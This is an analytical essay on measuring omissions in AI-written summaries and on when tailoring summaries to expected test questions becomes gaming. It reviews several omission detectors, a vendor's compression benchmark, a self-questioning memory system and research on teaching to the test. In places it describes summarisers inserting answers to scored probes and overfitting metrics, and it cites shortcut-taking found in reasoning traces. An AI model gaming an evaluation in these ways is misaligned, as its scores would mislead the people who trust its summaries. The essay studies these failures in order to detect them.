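The test data were 80 pairs of short meeting summaries from QMSum, a dataset of meeting transcripts with questions about them. Each pair had an original summary and a copy in which a rule-based edit had removed one fact or made it vague. For example, one edit changed "nearly three quarters of primary schools" to "a large share". The results are AUROC values, which give the probability that a randomly chosen summary with an omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without, with 0.5 being chance.

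With up to three changes, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on which of four models computed the probabilities. The best of eight other methods, which used a small model to decide whether the summary implied the fact, scored 0.640. Two methods used Qwen2.5-14B as a judge. One combined its verdict on the fact with a small model's and scored 0.622, and the other polled it eight times about omissions and scored 0.552.

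None of the eight methods involved asking a reader questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether this approach beats question answering. For the pair about schools, asking what share of them did well would probably distinguish the two summaries. Several of the eight were also local imitations of published methods, and a stronger model told exactly which fact to look for might score much higher than 0.640.

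Karkehabadi and colleagues also ran controls to find out what the score responds to. These used a single change to each source:

| What changed in the source | Falcon-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact itself | 0.779 | 0.756 | 0.713 | 0.764 |
| A change that belonged to another example | 0.533 | 0.553 | 0.543 | 0.533 |
| The fact, deleted | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.731 | 0.764 |
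| An unrelated passage, deleted | 0.493 | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.527 |
| The fact itself, minus the effect of rewording it | 0.610 | 0.594 | 0.591 | 0.624 |

The wrong change and the unrelated deletion both gave results near chance, so the score depends on the particular fact. Deleting the fact worked as well as replacing it, so a developer would not need to invent plausible alternatives.

In the last row, the method did only a little better than chance. For this test, the researchers reworded each fact without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the rewording from the effect of changing the fact. Much of the original score must therefore come from wording that the summary shares with the source, so the method could treat a fact as omitted when the summary states it in different words. Results by type of fact fit this explanation. AUROC was 0.888 for quantities, which a summary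 usually copies, and 0.719 for the reasons behind decisions, though these groups had only 20 and 24 pairs.

In one failure, the complete summary had "two years" and the edited copy had "several years". Changing the source to "four years" should have affected the complete summary more, but it affected the copy slightly more, and deleting the duration didn't help. The paper also counts it as a problem that replacing "simple" with "straightforward" produced almost no difference between the two summaries, but that seems right, because the fact was still the same.

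Using several changes instead of one may matter less than the headline comparison implies. On Falcon-7B, it raised AUROC from 0.779 to 0.825, but a single change picked at random averaged 0.809 over 20 tries, so the single change in the table was probably an unlucky choice. The researchers also found construction defects in 12 of the 80 pairs, although removing these hardly altered the results.

### Would this catch an inserted answer?

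The method measures whether a summary depends on a fact, but a summary can depend on a fact that nobody could recover from it. For example, an inserted answer might be "The bridge is 14 tonnes short of its design load". If the safe load in the report changes from 26 to 31 tonnes, the shortfall becomes 9 tonnes, and a scoring model that can subtract will assign "14" a lower probability. The score would then suggest that the summary covers the safe load, even though an engineer can't get that figure from it.

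A writer can also take an answer from the wording of the question. Suppose the probe is "Has the safe load fallen to 26 tonnes?" and the writer copies the figure without consulting the report. The figure is also in the report, so changing it there still makes the summary less likely under the scoring model. Because that model didn't write the summary, we can't tell from its probabilities whether the writer took the figure from the question or the report. If the figure weren't in the report, there would be no fact to change, and an ordinary check for unsupported claims would work better.

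Karkehabadi and colleagues leave the meeting question out of the scoring prompt, which can prevent a fact that the summary states from being mistaken for an omission. If the prompt contained "26 tonnes", the summary might remain likely whatever the report said.

A developer can find out where the writer got the figure by altering the report before the writer starts, as in the earlier check on readers. If the writer still gives 26, the figure came from the question or the writer's memory.

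### Learning what matters from past summaries

COVERAGE-TRACE has the developer choose the facts. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) instead learn this choice from summaries that clinicians wrote. Their data cover 5,000 hospital admissions, with 2.9 million sentences of notes and a clinician's short summary of each stay.

GPT-5-mini compared every sentence in the notes with the clinician's summary and gave it one of three labels:

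| Label | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The summary states the same fact | 5.9% |
| 1 | The sentence supports something in the summary but adds a detail, such as a value or a date | 30.5% |
| 0 | The sentence supports nothing in the summary | 63.5% |

A smaller model then learned to predict which sentences would get a 1 or a 2, using their wording, position and surrounding sentences. To check a new AI-written summary, this model ranks the sentences in the patient's notes by importance. A language model compares the top 100 with the summary and gives each one of the same three labels. OmitEHR lists those that get a 0 as possible omissions.

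A sentence with label 1 counts as covered, even though the summary lacks its detail. If the bridge summary mentions a reduced safe load without the figure, OmitEHR would probably not list the figure as missing. Many of the COVERAGE-TRACE pairs contain this kind of omission, and it may be common. In the 25 AI-written summaries that the researchers studied most closely, a quarter of the sentences they checked had label 1.

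The importance model ranked sentences slightly better than GPT-5-mini asked to judge importance directly (AUROC 0.828 against 0.806). But GPT-5-mini had also supplied the labels for this test, and those labels matched each of two clinicians on only about 70% of sentences. On 300 sentences labeled by the clinicians, GPT-5-mini scored higher (0.857 against 0.820), though the difference was not statistically significant.

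A fairer test of the whole system is whether clinicians agree that the listed sentences should have been in the summary. Two of them reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of the 25 summaries, without knowing which system had produced them. The comparison system used GPT-5-mini to judge importance:

| Clinicians' verdict on 250 candidates | OmitEHR | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|
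| Both confirmed an omission | 28.4% | 6.8% |
| Only one confirmed it | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Both rejected it | 43.6% | 66.8% |

OmitEHR found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed, compared with 3.3 for the other system. It also cost about a sixth as much to run as a system that used one language model for every step. Of the candidate omissions that at least one clinician rejected, clinicians objected to 82% because the information was not important enough and to 37% because the summary already contained it.

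The clinicians may have confirmed omissions too readily, because each candidate came with a short AI-written explanation of its context and the candidates included no known non-omissions. No one read the full notes to count the omissions OmitEHR missed. It could easily have missed many, since its top 100 sentences contained only 52% of those with label 1 or 2. An average admission in the test set had about 220 such sentences, so the top 100 could not have included them all.

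A model that learns what is important from past summaries also learns their gaps. If engineers' summaries have always left out warnings about road salt, a model trained on them will rank those warnings low, and nobody will check whether a new summary includes them. The clinicians' review couldn't reveal such gaps either, because the clinicians saw only candidates that had already ranked high.

Such gaps seem to be common in clinical notes. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one significant discrepancy in every note. In the larger dataset, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. Their standard was strict, and a short note can reasonably leave out some of what a patient said. But a model trained on these notes would learn the careless omissions along with the sensible ones.

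### How much of the source to reread

A developer who wants a limit on missed omissions has to accept more false alarms. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) have a model score each sentence of a medical record for importance and for absence from the summary. A clinician sees the sentence only if each score passes its threshold. They set the two thresholds together, using documents with known omissions, so that, with 95% confidence, at most 15% of a document's omissions stay hidden on average.

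Clinicians had to look at 29% of the sentences for conversations between doctors and patients. For longer documents that the summariser had to shorten much more, the figure was 62% to 72%, which is not far from rereading the source. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians found 50.4% of omissions without CARE and 60.3% with it.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the list of known omissions. GPT-5 produced that list using human-written summaries to judge what was important, so the list can also omit things those summaries left out.

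### Comparing facts with and without probes

None of these methods establishes why a fact is missing. A summary may leave out the salt warning because no probe covered it, or because any writer with one page would have left it out. To separate the two, a developer can compare how much a tuned text keeps of the facts that have probes and of those that don't, then do the same for an untuned text of equal length. Suppose a longer summary of the bridge report gives these results:

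| | Facts with probes | Facts without probes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned text | 95% | 30% | 65 points |
| Untuned text | 50% | 48% | 2 points |

The effect of tuning is the difference between the two rows:

$$D = (95 - 30) - (50 - 48) = 63 \text{ points}$$

The untuned text is necessary because probes often cover important facts, which a good writer would keep anyway. If the untuned text had also kept far more of the facts with probes than of those without, tuning would not have caused most of the 65-point difference.

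The 63 points combine a 45-point gain on facts with probes and an 18-point loss on the others. Only the loss reflects omissions, so a developer should look at the two figures separately. A writer that made room for probed facts by cutting padding could gain the 45 points without losing any other facts. Here the writer replaced unprobed facts with probed ones. If 57 of the report's 200 facts have probes, both texts contain about 97.

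The comparison is most reliable if the developer lists the facts first and chooses at random which ones get probes. Choosing whole passages is better than choosing single facts, because an unprobed fact may survive only because it shares a sentence with a probed one. One report is enough to detect an effect of 63 points. If the facts were independent, the standard error for one report would be about nine points, so detecting an effect of ten points would require a dozen reports or more.

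This version detects item-level overfitting. To detect type-level overfitting, a developer could train two writers identically, except that one gets probes about names and dates and the other gets probes about causes and costs. Both would then summarise new reports at the same length. If each keeps more of its own types of fact and fewer of the other's, the probes must have caused the difference.

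No published study appears to have run this comparison on a writer trained by probes, but several have done similar work. Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Memory Summarization in Utility Intent*, use the term "collateral erasure" for when a writer who sees one question and its answer discards evidence needed to answer others. Their system, MemSuit, is designed to prevent this. A teacher model writes one note for the known question and separate notes on the rest of the conversation, and a student model learns to write all of them without seeing the question.

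Lei and colleagues also gave a writer examples of notes tailored to one type of question, then tested it on questions it had not seen. The examples helped most when the new questions were of the same type, but they also helped with the other type. Fitting notes to one type of question therefore doesn't always make them worse for another. However, the notes used for comparison came from a small model that had left out much of the useful evidence, so results on both types had plenty of room to improve.

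*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* includes another part of the test, comparing how many source items a summariser keeps before and after training. The trained summariser kept more. But the training reward uses no questions, so there are no probed and unprobed items to compare.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, measured how often models with no special training leave out findings that a narrow instruction doesn't ask about. Each of 64 invented radiology cases contained a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When the instruction was to report all significant findings, reports from four models included the emergency almost every time. When it was to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, the emergency appeared in 8% of GPT-4o's reports and 48% of Claude Sonnet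 4.6's. Part of the difference comes from following the instruction, since the open one asked for other findings. A summariser trained on probes gets no such instruction, and might omit less or more.

In a smaller test with 24 cases, Shin gave a second model an open-ended instruction to look for what was missing, and the model restored every omitted finding. An auditor of a tuned summary should likewise work without seeing the probes, because they could narrow its attention.

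The full comparison would be easy to run with Gorischek's Knowledge Compressor, whose agent shortens an article while checking it against fixed questions. The same agent could write another version of equal length without the questions, and someone could then count how many of the article's facts each version keeps. The developer would first have to set aside some of the questions at random, because the full set leaves few facts untested.

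## When tailoring to expected questions is useful and when it is gaming

An engineer who has to repair a bridge and a finance officer who has to pay for the work need different pages of the same report. If each explains what they need, a good writer produces two summaries with little overlap. Fitting the text to expected questions makes it better here, but it was a fault in earlier examples because people used the text and its score differently.

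Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, dismissed the general-purpose summary as an illusion. Even a summary that mirrors its source relies on its readers knowing as much as the source's readers. She considered purpose the most important influence on a summary. She called a situation *tied* when the writer knows in advance who will use the summary, when and for what, as with product descriptions for a particular sales drive, and *floating* when the writer doesn't, as with a journal of abstracts. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) found that researchers still paid little attention to purpose.

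### Writing for a known question

Query-focused summarisation starts from a question the user has already asked. *Surveying the Landscape of Text Summarization with Deep Learning* (2023) contrasts it with generic summarisation, which is meant to capture the source's most important information for any reader. Simple query-focused systems match words, ranking a sentence higher if it contains a whole phrase from the query than if it contains only a single query word.

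The main argument for tailoring to expected questions is that a writer who doesn't know the question may leave out the answer. *Automatic Summarization System coupled with a Question-Answering System (QAAS)* (2009) makes this argument and writes a separate summary for each question. In the counting model, a generic page with 40 of 200 equally useful facts has a 20% chance of containing the one a user needs. A writer who knows the question can include that fact every time and use far less space.

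*Does This Summary Answer My Question?* (2024) points out that most query-focused systems don't explicitly consider whether the user can answer the question from the summary, and proposes modelling how the user will understand the text. By that standard, a probe score is a sensible target, because the probe is the user's own question.

Research on shortening prompts makes the same distinction. *COMI* (2026) calls methods that use the question "task-aware" and those that don't "task-agnostic". According to *ATACompressor* (2026), methods that pack a text into a few special tokens often lose content the task needs because they don't use the question when compressing.

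The opposing view is that notes for unknown readers must stay general. *Automatic Text Summarization Methods* (2022) points out that query-based summaries give a poor overview of a document, so people still need generic ones. A reader with a new question can't recover what the writer left out unless the source is available.

*Beyond Token Savings* (2026) shows how an average can hide such losses. An agent solved 53 of 100 tasks with its full history and 52 with one compression method, but it failed eight of the original 53 and solved seven new ones. Depending on the method, it failed between six and 14 of the tasks it had originally solved. Some of this turnover is probably chance, because an agent that solves a task about half the time may solve it in one run and fail it in the next. The paper recommends choosing the compression method to suit the task, which works when the agent knows its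 task but not when notes are written for unknown tasks.

### Four checks

Tailoring becomes gaming when someone treats the score as evidence about uses that the text was not written to serve. Four questions help to identify this:

| | Reply to one query | Handover notes for a coding agent | Discharge summary | Notes for an exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the same users ask new questions? | No | Yes, mostly of familiar kinds | Yes, some of them unforeseen | Yes, in the exam |
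| What needs evidence from the source? | The answer | Decisions and file changes | Diagnoses and doses | The method behind each answer |
| Is the scope clear? | Yes, from the query | Only if the notes state it | Readers expect everything important | Yes, if it follows the syllabus |
| Who else may rely on it? | Usually nobody | Later agents and human reviewers | Family doctor, pharmacist, next hospital | Anyone who trusts the grade |

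**Does the gain persist on new questions from the same users?** Suppose a developer tunes handover notes on one set of questions and the score rises from 60% to 90%. If the score on fresh questions from the same engineers rises from 60% to 85%, most of the gain is useful. If it doesn't rise, the notes are only better for the old questions. Notes based on a leaked exam paper would fail this check because they would be little help with a different paper. The check doesn't apply to a reply to a single query, which has no later questions to serve.

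A reader should be able to trace the answers to evidence in the source. "The bridge is 14 tonnes short" passes if the text also gives the two figures behind it, 40 and 26 tonnes, and says where the report states them. This is the main check for a reply to one query, because a writer that knows the question can insert the answer whether or not the source supports it. *Thinking as Compression* detected shortcuts in 71.67% of traces after removing its rule against them. The check doesn't detect omissions, so a discharge summary could pass with every dose correct and a drug allergy missing.

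**Does the text state its scope?** A line such as "This page covers loads only; see the report for costs and warnings" takes up little space and lets readers see what is missing. It helps an agent that can still open the report. It won't help if another system copies the page without that line, or if the writer doesn't know what it left out. A scope statement also wouldn't excuse a discharge summary that omitted a patient's allergy, since the next doctor may have nothing else to read.

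**Will someone with other needs rely on it?** The answer determines how much the other questions matter. If only the person who asked will read a reply, traceable evidence is enough. Many people use a discharge summary, so it needs broad coverage even if the doctor who requested it had one question in mind. Exam notes are unusual because the people at risk never see them. A student may reasonably study only what the exam covers, but an employer who trusts the grade could be misled about how well the student knows the rest of the subject.

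### Factory's test of its own summaries

Factory, which makes coding agents, published a test that is hard to classify. *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025) compared Factory's summaries of long programming sessions with those from OpenAI and Anthropic. At each point where a session needed compression, a model answered four questions using only the compressed history. GPT-5.2 then graded the answers from 0 to 5 on six qualities, such as accuracy and completeness. Factory scored 3.70, Anthropic 3.44 and OpenAI 3.35.

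Factory's summaries have required sections, and these closely match the probes:

| Type of probe | Example | Factory's section | Anthropic's section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | What was the original error message? | Session intent, in part | Analysis, perhaps |
| Artifact (here, a file) | Which files have we modified? | File modifications | Files |
| Continuation | What should we do next? | Next steps | Pending tasks |
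| Decision | What did we decide about the Redis issue? | Decisions made | None with that name |

On a favourable reading, both the sections and the probes reflect what programmers need. An agent that forgets which files it changed may make conflicting edits, so a section for files is good design. The probes came from over 36,000 messages of real work and covered details of each session, so a fixed list of headings could not contain the answers. The headings could at most cause type-level overfitting, which does little harm if the types are the right ones.

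A less favourable reading is that Factory chose questions its product's headings already covered. No probe type was specifically about a user's preferences, a failed approach or a security warning. On questions about files, Factory reports scores of 3.6 for its own summaries and 2.8 for OpenAI's compressed history. That lead of 0.8 is more than twice its overall lead of 0.35, as one would expect if the matching section of its summaries helped.

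The headings can't easily explain Factory's lead over Anthropic, whose summaries have similar sections. Factory credits its method of merging new material into an existing summary, because rewriting the whole summary each time can lose details. However, it gave each competitor's system the same stretch of conversation to summarize. If that was the raw conversation, those systems never had to rewrite an earlier summary, so the test didn't measure the loss of detail that merging is meant to prevent.

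The scoring also has weaknesses. The judge was given the compressed history, but a reference answer only "when available". Without one, it could check whether an answer agreed with the summary, but not whether the summary had left something out. Factory describes the overall score as a plain average of the six qualities, but averaging its published figures gives 3.96, 3.77 and 3.72, which would shrink its leads from 0.26 and 0.35 to about 0.19 and 0.24. One possible reason is that the judge didn't score every answer on all six qualities. Factory's summaries also kept 1.4% of the original tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's 0.7% and slightly more than Anthropic's 1.3%.

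The results therefore support only the narrow claim that Factory's summaries help a model answer the kinds of question their headings cover. Outside engineers could test a broader claim by writing probes from the sessions without seeing the headings. Factory argues that the proper measure is the number of tokens an agent needs to finish a task, but it reports no results for that.

### Guessing the questions in advance

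Factory knew the types of question in its test. But *Remember Before You're Asked* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes MemDream, a memory system that has to guess what users will ask. While the agent answers users, MemDream tests its own notes with questions and repairs the ones it can't retrieve.

The system stores notes as a network with links between related ones. It gives each note $v$ a weakness score:

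$$\phi(v) = \lambda_1\Big(1-\frac{\deg(v)}{\max_u \deg(u)}\Big) + \lambda_2 \max_{u\in N(v)}\cos(e_v,e_u) + \lambda_3\,\frac{t_{\text{now}}-t_v}{T}$$

The first term is high if the note has few links, $\deg(v)$. The second is high if the note nearly duplicates one of its neighbours, $N(v)$, judged by the similarity of their numerical representations, $e$. The third grows with the time since anyone last used the note, and the $\lambda$ values set the balance between the terms. Three agents, all versions of one small language model, then work in turn:

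1. The *Dreamer* picks a weak note and a related note with no link to it, and writes a question that needs both. It takes the expected answer from the stored text.
2. The system searches its memory for that question. If the search fails, the *Analyst* decides whether the fact was buried in a long note, scattered across several, or crowded out by duplicates or trivial notes.
3. The *Consolidator* extracts the fact, writes a linking summary, merges notes, or lowers a note's priority in later searches to a fifth of its former value.
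4. The system repeats the questions and continues until the answers are good enough or it reaches a limit.

In one example, one note records a user's severe nut allergy and another records a love of baking. The Dreamer generates a question about what to keep in mind when recommending baking recipes. The search ranks the allergy note eleventh, too low to reach the reader, so the Consolidator merges the two notes. The merged note is useful, but it adds a warning against peanut butter. The original mentions only a nut allergy and avoiding tree nuts, and peanuts are not tree nuts. The expected answer contained the same addition, although Lu and colleagues say that expected answers come word for word from memory. Their audit found no unsupported numbers or dates in 59 merged notes, but checking numbers and dates would not catch this error. Someone could catch it by following the links back to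 the original notes.

On LoCoMo, MemDream reached an F1 of 55.1, compared with 51.2 for the best earlier system. Without self-questioning it scored 52.1, so the questions added about three points. On MemoryAgentBench, it averaged 54.2 over nine tasks, 9.1 points more than the runner-up, O-Mem. Six of those points come from a single task on which O-Mem scored 2, far below every other system, so something may have gone wrong there. When a smaller model read the notes on LoCoMo, MemDream led O-Mem by 1.8 points in a matched comparison, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to 10.2.

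Guessing at questions differs from seeing the scored ones because the guesses depend only on the notes, so the finished memory carries no information, in Xu and Raginsky's terms, about which questions ended up in the test. If a guess covers the same fact as a test question, the system has correctly predicted what a user would need, and its higher score reflects a real improvement. Lu and colleagues also checked for leaks by comparing 50 of the system's questions with the test questions on the same conversations, and found no close matches in wording.

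Guesses about future questions can still be wrong. In a test of the training method on new conversations, the average reward was 0.198 without self-questioning, 0.241 with the system's own questions and 0.262 with real future questions. The system's questions therefore gave about two thirds of the gain that real ones did, although these averages varied considerably. Running the repair loop 20 times, about ten times more than usual, lowered the accuracy of answers and the share of rare facts retained by 12% to 13%.

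The normal system only lowers the priority of some notes. When a version permanently deleted those notes instead, F1 fell to 41.0, eleven points below the score with no self-questioning. The system's guesses were good enough to rank notes, but not to choose which ones to delete.

### Teaching to the test

Schools have faced this problem for much longer. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, classified the ways teachers prepare students for tests and the likely effect of each on whether higher scores mean more learning. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, explains the classification, which has rough parallels in generated text:

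| Preparation | In a school | In a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching more or better | More lessons, more effort, better methods | Less padding and clearer wording, so that more facts fit |
| Reallocation | More time on tested topics and less on others | Probed facts replace unprobed ones |
| Coaching | Practice with incidental features, such as question format | Wording that suits the reader or grader |
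| Cheating | Giving students the answers | Inserting answers to the scored questions |

Reallocation is the hardest to judge because it can help or harm. Koretz distinguishes an item's *test weight*, its effect on the score, from its *inference weight*, its importance to the conclusions people want to draw from the score. Suppose a writer raises a summary's coverage of loads from 40% to 80% and drops its coverage of warnings from 40% to zero. If half of the probes are about loads and none are about warnings, the probe score rises by 20 points. If loads are also 50% of what users need and warnings are 20%, usefulness rises by 12 points (0.5 × 40 − 0.2 × 40). But if loads are 10% of what users need and warnings are 30%, usefulness falls by 8 points (0.1 × 40 − 0.3 × 40).

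Coaching can make a single skill look stronger than it is. Koretz describes students who memorise common sets of side lengths, such as 3, 4 and 5, and so answer questions about Pythagoras's theorem without understanding it. Predictable tests make this easier. In New York, 11 of the 12 questions on one standard about percentages took one of two forms.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, measured the result in a large, poor urban district. The district had replaced one commercial test, which they call Test C, with another, Test B. Four years later, they gave Test C again to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools. The mathematics scores are in school years and months, so 3.7 is average for a pupil in the spring of third grade:

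| Test | Year | Score of the median school |
|---|---|---|
| Test C, used by the district | 1986 | 4.25 |
| Test B, first year | 1987 | 3.7 |
| Test B, fourth year | 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C, given by the researchers | 1990 | 3.8 |

Scores on Test B had risen by about six months, but pupils did four months worse on Test C than pupils had in 1986. The researchers also gave 136 pupils a version of Test B with new questions of the same design, and their mathematics scores hardly changed, so the pupils had not just memorised particular questions. Weak motivation on a test that didn't count can't explain much of the gap either. New questions from the same generator can likewise fail to reveal overfitting to a type of question.

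The evidence was less consistent in reading, where one comparison of Tests B and C in 1990 found almost no difference. The 1986 scores may also have been too high, since the district's schools were used to Test C at the time. But later results point the same way. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state test but did not rise on the national test, even though state law required the state test to follow the national test's framework.

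Researchers disagree about how much pressure on schools is to blame for inflated test scores. *Source of Lake Wobegon* considers a rival explanation, lax test security. Some gains from preparation are also real. *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* found an average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation across 28 studies, and suggests that it could come from knowledge of the subject or from skills specific to the test. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, argues that students who find learning difficult learn more when they know what the exam covers, because they are unlikely to study everything. Knowing the expected questions may similarly help a writer who has too little space to cover everything.

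The comparison with generated text has limits. A student who practises one kind of problem may get better at others, but a finished page can't learn, although its reader may draw inferences from it. Synthetic training data is closer to teaching because a model learns from it, as in SEAL. Changes in teaching are also harder to identify than changes in a text. Koretz and Hamilton (2003) tried surveying teachers about how they responded to tests, and the most promising questions included actual test items. A developer can compare a tuned summary with an untuned one, fact by fact.

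The biggest difference is what the score is supposed to mean. Parents and employers read a mathematics score as evidence about mathematics in general, so a student who can answer only the tested questions has misled them. A reply to one query is meant to answer only that query, so it can be excellent even if it is useless for every other question about the bridge.
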